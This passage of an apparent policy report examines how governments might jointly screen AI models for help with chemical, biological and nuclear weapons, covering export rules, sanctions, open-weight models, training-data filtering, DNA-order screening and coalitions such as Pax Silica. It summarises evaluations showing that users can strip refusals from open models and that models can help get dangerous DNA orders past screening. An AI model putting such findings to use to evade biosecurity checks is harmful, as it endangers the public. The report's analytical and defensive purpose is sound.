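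The rule does not ban American chips for data centres in allied countries, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it does require them to investigate their customers' ownership on behalf of a foreign regulator. Those already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The burden is heavier for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, since shipments of advanced chips to them now need a licence whatever the purpose. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports, so a Malaysian data centre company must wait for a licence that its American competitors in Malaysia can avoid.

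The rule also has the same legal weakness as the order against Anthropic. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and the bill that would give it authority over remote access has not passed. A court could strike down the rule's coverage of remote access, which is the part that matters most here.

### Sanctions and criminal cases

Financial sanctions can hurt a company that needs neither American chips nor European customers. Since 2005 the United States has been able to freeze the property of people who support the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the EU has had a sanctions list for chemical weapons since 2018. Neither clearly covers a developer that only skipped a test, so governments would probably need a new legal basis. If the United States sanctioned the company, banks in many countries would stop serving it to protect their own access to dollars.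 The threat works best on a company with foreign investors. A company that earns its money at home in local currency can keep operating, and others can trade through front companies.

Such sanctions have hurt allied companies before. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade its companies to comply. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project anyway, because losing its American financing would have cost it more.

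Cooperation between states on criminal cases is much better at catching the man in D than at disciplining the company. To convict him, D's prosecutors need his conversations with the model, which are on servers in B that a company in C controls. Formal requests between governments often take months. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let police in one country order data directly from companies in the other. Members of a screening arrangement could make similar agreements.

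Extradition normally requires that the act be a crime in both countries. Making a biological weapon is a crime almost everywhere, partly because Resolution 1540 requires every UN member to outlaw it for private persons. Releasing an untested model is not a crime in C, so C would not extradite the company's managers. They could still be arrested while travelling abroad. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. Within weeks the company, which is based in Dubai, said it would give authorities more data about suspected criminals. Durov is also a French citizen, which made the case easier. If democracies arrest foreign executives for lacking the required paperwork, other governments can arrest executives from democracies on similar grounds.

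### The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Any of these measures fails if another country supplies what the first country withheld. Governments have dealt with this problem in weapons exports for decades without a common enforcer.

The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with materials from Western companies. Its 42 countries and the EU agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment that could help a weapons programme. Each member puts the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. When a member refuses an export, it tells the others, and they have agreed not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting that member. The group has no treaty, inspectors or penalties, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

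Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also report refusals of dual-use exports, but one member may approve a sale that another has just refused, as long as it reports the approval. In 2024 several members stopped waiting for Russia to agree to new lists and introduced matching national controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment. The United States then waived its licence requirement for exports of those items to countries with equivalent controls, which gave governments a commercial reason to tighten their own laws.

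The Australia Group's method would suit AI screening well. Suppose the company in C refuses a biological test and A therefore refuses to rent it chips. A would notify the other members, and B would consult A before accepting the same customer. The test's secret questions could stay in A. But the method depends on members wanting the same thing, because A could complain but not stop B from accepting the company. Refusing to sell fermenters to a suspicious buyer costs a country one contract, whereas refusing a leading AI developer might cost it billions in investment.

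### Accepting another country's test

A company that wants to comply can face contradictory laws in two countries. The June order would have prevented Anthropic from showing Fable 5 to British testers without an American licence. If British law had required a test in Britain before the model went on sale there, the company could not have satisfied both governments. Under mutual recognition, the American institute would have tested the model in the United States and Britain would have accepted the result. No two governments are known to have agreed to accept each other's tests of whether AI models can help with weapons.

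Regulators in other fields already rely on each other's checks. Since 2019 the EU and the United States have relied on each other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people. Aviation authorities largely accept each other's approvals of new aircraft, though that trust can fail. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the European regulator insisted on its own review and cleared the plane two months after the American regulator did. An agreement on AI tests would need a similar right for each country to conduct its own review when something goes wrong.

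Recognition also makes a safe model less likely to fail by mistake. Suppose ten countries each test a safe model, and each test wrongly fails it 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one test (1 − 0.95^10). If all ten countries accept one country's test, the chance is 5%. A wrong result might lead a company to abandon a harmless product.

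A company that can choose its tester may keep applying until one passes its model. If each of ten countries wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the company has an 89% chance of success (1 − 0.8^10). The real chance would be lower, because testers use similar methods and would often make the same errors. Members could prevent repeat applications by assigning each model to one tester and reporting every failure to all the others, as Australia Group members do with refused exports.

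If A, B and D had such an agreement, the company in C could take one test in A, where it was already renting chips, and use the result to sell in all three. If it refused, it would lose the chips, the servers and the customers at once. C's government would then have a reason to join, because its companies could take the test at home.

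## What happens when model weights are public?

The company in country C could also publish its weights. Anyone in A, B or D could then download the model and run it without the company's help. A government could still fine the company or deny it chips, which might deter it from publishing its next model, but nobody could recall the copies of this one.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot see how people use their copies. It would not notice someone asking 50 related questions about a pathogen, and it could not cut off that person's access. Users can also weaken or remove the safeguards trained into the model. The decision to publish is therefore the last one that a regulator can control.

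### How far behind are open models?

The best open models have so far trailed the best closed ones, which gives governments some time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January. It had earlier estimated three months.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, covered only hacking. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

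CAISI, the American institute, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best at each date | General | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, including hacking and science | 8 |
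| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; hacking | 6; 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The estimated gap between open and closed models depends on which tests are used. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only two months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That is plausible, since developers can see the questions in advance and prepare their models for them.

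Suppose a closed model with a dangerous new ability appears on 1 January, and a screening law forces its developer to put it behind strong safeguards. If the law does not cover open models and they are four to eight months behind, anyone will be able to download the same ability sometime between 1 May and 1 September. A law that covers only closed models may therefore delay public access to each such ability by just four to eight months, if open models lag by the same amount in weapons help.

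Nobody knows whether the four-month lag also applies to weapons help. UK AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities, and CAISI's figures suggest that the gap varies a great deal by subject. On a hacking test, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview scored 93%. The science test is too easy to separate the best models, but weapons help depends more on science than on hacking, so the lag for weapons help could be shorter than four months.

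The delay before open models match restricted ones may already have ended in some cases. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make CBRN weapons. On Epoch's index of general capability, Opus 4 scores 143, while Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released 11 months later, scores 152. The index does not measure how much a model helps with weapons, but if Anthropic's caution was justified in 2025, it is reasonable to assume that models warranting the same caution are now free to download.

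### Tests of open models for weapons help

There is no publicly known good comparison of how much open and closed models help with CBRN weapons. The published tests cover parts of the question, mostly in biology, and nearly all the testers had an interest in the result.

For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biology questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would have looked as dangerous as one that gave good ones.

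The comparison was also uneven. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their companies' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use on its service. The results fairly represent what an attacker could obtain, but they don't reliably show which developer trained its model more carefully.

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to beat Chinese AI. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a press release from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that the report showed "American AI dominates". In a later report, CAISI measured how heavily Kimi K2 Thinking censors its answers in Chinese, which has nothing to do with weapons. But there are some reasons to trust the measurements. CAISI committed in advance to its set of tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its four-month figure for GLM-5.2's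 hacking matches the British figure.

Reflection AI, an American start-up, published much more about biology when it released its first open-weight model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models, all of them open. All 13 scored between 48% and 61% on a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, where a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists. The best open model scored 56% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a version of that test with images, so the similar scores may not show similar ability.

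Results like these no longer surprise testers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first matched its experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now beat them by up to 60%.

Reflection also measured how often models refused 398 high-risk biology requests. Beam refused 65% of them, and ten of the other models refused 36% or less. Because users can undo refusals, these rates show how carefully a developer prepared its model but not how safe the published copies will be.

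The company then ran a small trial with 20 people with no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a more capable open model. Each had five hours to write a plan for a biological weapons task. An expert gave 17 of the 20 plans a score of zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user's 56 points made up about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection's trial can't support its conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It had no comparison group using only the internet, so it did not measure uplift. One high score among ten users is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The many scores of zero are consistent with the larger laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices gained little, but nobody in Reflection's trial did any laboratory work.

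Reflection also rates Beam's danger as "Limited" for chemical weapons, and Reflection's four risk categories leave out nuclear and radiological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, calls the field of such testing methodologically immature and often opaque. Keeping dangerous details secret is sensible, but it makes developers' results hard to compare.

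### When every release looks harmless

Reflection judges Beam mainly by whether it adds to the danger from open models already available. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used similar reasoning for an open-weight coding model. It found that the model did no better than comparable open models on chemical and biological tests, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe.

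For a single release, this is a good argument. If an attacker can already download a better model, withholding a worse one protects nobody.

Judging each new model only by how much help it adds beyond existing models fails if every developer does it. Suppose each new model gives 5% more help than the best one before it, and every developer considers 5% immaterial. After 15 releases the help has roughly doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1), although every developer met its own standard. A screening arrangement would need a threshold that stays fixed when somebody publishes a more dangerous model.

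### Testing before publication

Anyone testing an open-weight model has to assume that its safeguards will fail, and should therefore measure what a skilled user could get from the model after altering it. OpenAI did something like this in August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and concluded that even this copy stayed below its "High" capability level.

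The test also has to have different consequences for models with public weights than for models sold as a service. Anthropic can sell access to a model that reaches its CB-1 threshold because filters screen the public's use of it. A developer that published the weights of an equally capable model would have no such filters, so a law that used one threshold for both would have to forbid publishing the weights of a model while still allowing the sale of access to it.

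Current law would miss many open models. The EU's testing duties for models with systemic risk apply to both open and closed models, but these three open models fall below the threshold of 10^25 training operations: Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.8 × 10^24, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10^24) and DeepSeek V3.2 (4.2 × 10^24). GPT-5, which is closed, took about 6.6 × 10^25 on a rougher estimate. Larger open models may exceed the threshold, and the European Commission can apply the duties to smaller ones individually, but it would have to do so before the weights were public.

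Staged release would give a screening body time to test a model before its weights are public. The developer first offers the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and correct faults, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3 service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

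So two governments can test a Chinese model before its weights come out. But they tested only hacking and could run only some of their usual tests, and Moonshot is not known to have promised to wait for the result. Eleven days is also far too short for a trial that measures uplift. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after the model was published, when a bad result could only serve as a warning.

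A longer delay helps less against biological weapons than against hacking, because software companies can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, whereas a new vaccine takes months or years.

### Duties on hosting sites

A law could require the sites that distribute weights to check for a test certificate and remove models that failed the test. Developers and businesses get most open models from a few such sites, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, the best known. Removal would keep a dangerous model out of ordinary products but would do little to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one remaining copy, perhaps from a site in a country outside the arrangement.

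Companies that run open models for paying customers are a more promising target. A government could require them to filter questions and answers, as Anthropic does. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will therefore have to rent it from someone. The requirement would not cover people who run small or compressed models themselves on much cheaper machines, and every year the same ability fits into a smaller model.

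### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several small models from scratch. A filter searched the training text for terms connected with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed 8 to 9% of the documents. A milder version sent suspicious documents from the last stage of training to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

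The filtered models did badly on questions about dangerous biology but as well as before on other subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

This is the most encouraging result on open-weight safeguards, but it has several limits. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, about one-seventieth as many as Beam, and were weak even for their size. They were tested with harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for real weapons knowledge. The experiment also could not test whether a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

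The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Another type of safeguard helped, but nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining and supplied information together. They point out that a model that depends on a search tool may add little, because the user could have searched without it. They also admit that 10,000 retraining steps is not much for an attacker who can already run a hundred. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, since the research dataset they used and its test questions together cost more than $200,000 to prepare.

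Developers have been slow to adopt the full method. OpenAI says it filtered some CBRN material from the training data for gpt-oss. Reflection removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training data for Beam, but postponed filtering for particular harms until future models. A screening law could give credit for filtering, provided the finished model still had to pass the test. A law that required filtering but no test would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to search trillions of words, and it would deprive virologists of a useful tool.

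### Specialised biological models

Some models work with genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary language. Researchers use them to design drugs and enzymes, and the same ability could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen or toxin. Universities and small firms make many of these models and often publish the weights.

General AI laws tend not to cover open biological models. Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences that the American non-profit Arc Institute published in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's. It probably falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models anyway, because the Commission's guidelines describe those as models that can generate text, speech, images or video. Only the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order was low enough to cover a model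 of this size.

Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability, so here too, filtering does not guarantee that a model will remain without it.

These models mostly help people who already know a lot of biology, because someone has to choose what to design, judge the output and make it in a laboratory. They therefore add more to the risk covered by Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons made by experts, than to the risk from novices like those in the trials. A capable general model could narrow the gap between novices and experts by operating the specialised model for its user.

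A sensible law would cover these models by purpose and training data, with a much lower computing threshold. It would also have to exempt the great majority of biological models, which pose no such danger. Few university laboratories could pay for a serious test, so an AI institute would have to run it for them.

### The case for publishing

Open weights have large benefits. UK AISI notes that a hospital can run a model without sending patients' data to a foreign company, that users can adapt the model to their own work, and that nobody else can change or withdraw their copy. Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety research. The June 2026 order that switched off two Claude models for everyone shows why protection against withdrawal matters. It would not have interrupted a product that an Indonesian company had built on an open model.

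Reflection adds that publication spreads the benefits of AI among many people instead of a few companies. People outside the United States make this argument too. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes wide adoption of Chinese open models around the world. *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged delegates at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 to encourage open source, but argues that China may still need limits.

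Nearly all these benefits would remain if a rule blocked the release of only those models above a high threshold for weapons help. Hospitals could use models below the threshold, and researchers could study those above it on a supervised server. The stronger objection concerns who sets the threshold. An article in Just Security proposed American standards that would test, among other things, for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and predicted that no Chinese model would come close to passing. A government could use such a standard to protect its own companies. A screening arrangement should test only for weapons help and apply the same threshold to Beam and Kimi K3.

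### Screening orders for DNA

Even if dangerous models circulate, governments can still control what an attacker needs besides advice. These controls work whichever model the attacker uses, and even if he uses none.

For biological weapons, the most important checkpoint is at companies that make DNA to order. Before filling an order, a careful company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with most of the world's commercial capacity, have promised to do both, but an attacker could still order from any company that has not.

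The law is weaker than the industry's promises. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal money to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, but this left out private buyers. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but the replacement had not appeared by the end of the year. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported compulsory screening for federally funded institutions and said DNA companies should share information about suspicious customers. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers in December 2025, in its Biotech Act.

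The Australia Group's lists include genetic material from dangerous pathogens and some machines that make DNA, so members require licences to export them. But a licence does not ensure that a machine's owner screens the DNA it makes, and laboratories increasingly have their own machines. No treaty requires DNA screening, though a government could reasonably treat it as part of its duty under Resolution 1540 to control materials for biological weapons.

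AI is also making DNA orders harder to screen. Microsoft scientists and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. In Reflection's tests, the best of the 13 open models averaged 46% on a task that involves getting a dangerous order past screening. However, other AI models did the grading, and nobody ordered any DNA. DNA companies will need to update their screening software often, and AI institutes that test models for this ability should share their findings with the companies.

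Even perfect DNA screening would not stop someone who stole a pathogen from a laboratory or collected it in nature.

### Chemicals and nuclear material

Controls on chemicals have a much firmer legal basis. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) in three schedules. Members may not export the chemicals on the two stricter schedules to countries outside the treaty. The Australia Group controls exports of additional precursors.

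Controls on chemical precursors are weakest when the sale is inside a country. Industry uses many precursors in enormous quantities, and the Chemical Weapons Convention largely lets each member decide what a private buyer must show. The United States required facilities to secure their most dangerous chemicals and check their staff against terrorist lists, but Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023. Most AI laws do not cover explosives, but the EU's strict rules on explosives precursors are one of the better systems for controlling materials. Since 2021, members of the public have needed a licence to buy the most dangerous precursors above set concentrations, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

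Nuclear weapons are the easiest to control once model weights are public, because they require highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply and states guard closely. Radioactive sources for a radiological weapon are far more common, since hospitals and factories use them, and the international code for protecting them is not binding. Public weights add most to the danger from biological weapons, because DNA sellers may have no legal duty to screen orders.

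## What do states want from such coalitions?

Governments may join a coalition on AI for at least five reasons: to prevent terrorist attacks, to keep a technological lead, to win markets and set the standards in them, to hold influence over allies, or to get a say in rules that others would write without them. Most governments have several of these motives at once. The measures they have signed and enforced so far fit the commercial and strategic motives much better than the aim of preventing terrorism. The main American-led group, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains, and its members are not known to have agreed to test any model for help with weapons of mass destruction.

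### How to tell the motives apart

Official statements are weak evidence of motive, because nearly every government says it wants AI to be safe. A government's choices are better evidence. One that worried mainly about terrorists would want China in the coalition, since a Chinese model can help a terrorist as much as an American one can, while one that worried mainly about keeping its lead in AI would want China out. The table lists the choices we would expect from each motive.

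| Motive | Who would belong | What the rules would cover | Who would face sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing attacks | Every country with capable developers, including rivals | Help with weapons, with the same test for everyone | Any developer that skips or fails the test, including members' own |
| Keeping a lead | Countries that make chips and chip-making machines, without the main rival | Chips, machines, model weights and theft | The rival's companies, however safe their models |
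| Winning markets | As many customers as possible | Exports, investment and light, compatible rules | Almost nobody, because sanctions drive customers away |
| Influence over allies | Countries that depend on the leader's technology | Access to models and chips | Any member that displeases the leader |
| A voice in the rules | Countries without frontier developers | Votes, testing skills and guaranteed access | States that cut others off |

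Some actions fit more than one row. Denying chips to China slows a commercial rival, but it also slows the development of any Chinese model that might help a terrorist. A state's motives are easiest to tell apart when they would lead to different actions, as with a careful developer in a rival country and a careless one in a friendly country. The American chip rule of November 2026 is harder on the careful developer in the rival country than on the careless one in the friendly country.

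### Preventing attacks

States do have this motive. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which is consistent with the first row of the table. Ministers at Seoul named chemical and biological weapons, and the signatories of the Paris Call named all four CBRN categories. Washington and Beijing have also discussed the problem despite their rivalry. Before the two presidents met in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the governments would work on sharing ways to test advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

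The prediction fails for sanctions. The international agreements that name these weapons carry no penalties for developers. Other measures, such as the chip rule, do carry penalties but do not depend on a weapons test. Governments may care less about terrorists than they say, or they may not yet know how much help the models give. A government unsure of the danger has good reason to fund tests before it punishes anyone. The trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices gained little, makes the second explanation plausible. If it is right, better evidence of uplift should lead governments to accept penalties.

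### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories at the launch (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and 25 by August 2026. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven at the launch, so the number of early members is a little uncertain.

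The State Department presented Pax Silica as American diplomacy that builds coalitions, shapes markets and advances national interests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. VOA reports that the department also said it did not mean to isolate any one country. The Atlantic Council nevertheless describes the initiative as a coalition to compete with China, and that description is hard to dispute.

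Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The State Department's release, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), but there is no confirmation that they did.

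The signatories agree that they should protect sensitive technologies, including the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications, energy and data networks. They also plan working groups on five proposed subjects: policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key industries, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for supply chains, and the security and resilience of AI.

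The declaration comes close to addressing screening where it defines sensitive technologies to include those whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously threaten the participants' economic and national security. A model that helped a terrorist grow a pathogen would arguably qualify, and the working group on security could take up the subject. But the declaration does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it does not require a test or set a penalty. Most of the definition concerns theft and hostile governments.

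The membership also fits the supply-chain purpose. Nine governments had signed the Paris Call on evaluating models six days earlier, and only two of them, Britain and Japan, also signed this declaration. Canada signed the Paris Call but has only been a guest at Pax Silica. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the exclusion of Canada and Mexico among the common criticisms, along with complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

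The other members mostly describe their aims in economic terms. Israel wanted to secure AI infrastructure and depend less on foreign supply chains, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). When the EU joined in June, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentioned secure supplies of silicon and new opportunities for European business.

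### Markets and standards

A second Pax Silica text is about selling AI. At the June 2026 summit in Washington, 35 countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunities. They committed to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They also agreed to explore exporting AI technology jointly to partner countries, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports. Bahrain signed even though it was not a member of Pax Silica.

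More countries signed this statement than had joined Pax Silica itself, which fits the aim of finding customers. The statement may also make screening harder. If a government passed a compulsory testing law, its companies would complain that it had broken its promise on regulation. The government could reasonably reply that a narrow test for weapons help would affect very few AI products.

The American position on global AI rules can look contradictory. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Four months later, President Trump and three members of his cabinet discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global AI standards at the G7 summit in France, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss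 global AI rules* (2026).

The two positions are compatible if the administration objects to who writes the rules more than to having rules. American companies would benefit from standards that suited their products and that foreign regulators accepted. On this reading, the administration might agree to a common test of whether AI systems help with weapons if an American institute designed it, but refuse the same test from the UN.

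### Access as leverage over allies

The June 2026 order that switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed allies how much they depended on Washington. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, published in early July just after the government lifted the controls, argued that under Trump, shared values were no longer enough to make a country an American ally, and that partners also had to help the United States win the AI race. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 in stages that month because of the government's concerns.

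This is a reasonable interpretation of the administration's general conduct, but the June order is weak evidence that it withheld models to gain influence. The government gave a security reason and is not publicly known to have demanded anything from allies in return for access. The order also hurt an American company. Still, allies now know they can lose access overnight, which gives Washington influence even if it did not seek any.

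The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis of the initiative's early days, suggested a similar motive. The Netherlands had joined while the EU was only a guest, and the institute thought this suited American strategy because a fragmented Europe is easier for the United States to manage. The Commission signed for the whole EU in June, which counts against that interpretation.

A screening coalition would have the same problem. If its leader could cut off a member's access for any reason, the other members could not tell whether a cutoff was a safety decision or part of a trade dispute. They would want published criteria, advance notice and a right of appeal before they passed laws that depended on American models or American test results.

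### What the allies asked for

The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains three days after the order. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, several delegations discussed a way around it with Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. Under the plan, selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would get access to advanced American models. Three unnamed diplomats described the discussions to Reuters, whose report The Jerusalem Post published as *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The summit ended without an agreement on the plan, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

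The allies mainly wanted to defend themselves against hackers. Before the order, Anthropic had let selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including water, power and healthcare providers, use Mythos to scan their computer systems for weaknesses. Clubic reports that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. President Macron of France appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

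Weapons of mass destruction hardly came up in these reports, except when the AI companies mentioned bioterrorism. The G7 leaders issued a joint statement on frontier AI, but the work they assigned to officials in it concerned financial stability, productivity and jobs.

Two officials came closer to asking for a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls so that everyone applied similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". A European Commission spokesman said the EU would discuss access and cooperation with Washington, but its own laws were "not up for negotiation". The Emirates have more to gain from joining an American-designed system, whereas the EU already has a testing law and a market large enough to support it.

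Allies also responded by trying to depend less on the United States, even as the EU signed up to Pax Silica. In December, eight large European companies announced joint projects in chips, computing and AI at a conference in Paris. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said there that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. If these projects succeed, the American threat to withhold chips and models will have less effect in Europe.

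Allies resist American sanctions that would cost their own companies sales. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need, and it earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe. The MATCH Act, an American bill, would further restrict its sales and servicing in China. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose these restrictions, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Both governments signed the Paris Call, so they have accepted in principle that models need evaluation, but it is much less clear whether they would block ASML's sales to a country whose developers avoided evaluation.

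### China's alternative

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in that city. The government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Most of its 13 points concern development, including digital infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy and help for poorer countries. Only one deals mainly with safety, calling for risk assessments, testing and shared information about threats. The plan gives the UN the central role and contains no threat of sanctions.

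Broad membership, a focus on development and no penalties fit the table's prediction for a state that wants markets and a voice. China has many potential customers in countries that cannot afford the best American models or fear losing access to them. It also has an interest in discrediting coalitions that deny it chips. According to VOA, when reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings.

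China is still concerned about terrorism, since a terrorist with a pathogen would threaten Chinese cities too. An earlier Chinese text, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, urged governments to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. But the later plan does not require anyone to test a particular model before release, so a country could support it fully without examining any models.

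### The complaint from outside the clubs

Many countries are not close partners of either camp, and some have heard similar proposals before. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and the members that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Many governments think the five have not kept their promise. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

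India made this complaint most sharply. It stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after its 1974 nuclear test a group of supplier countries began coordinating their export rules. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon afterwards became foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". The same complaint about AI would be that the countries with the best models want to set the rules while they are ahead. A computing threshold or an expensive test could then exclude latecomers, while the founders would keep their models and the secret test questions.

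Supporters of such coalitions usually argue that states outside them also benefit, because an epidemic would spread to those states and would probably harm a country with few hospital beds more than a rich one.

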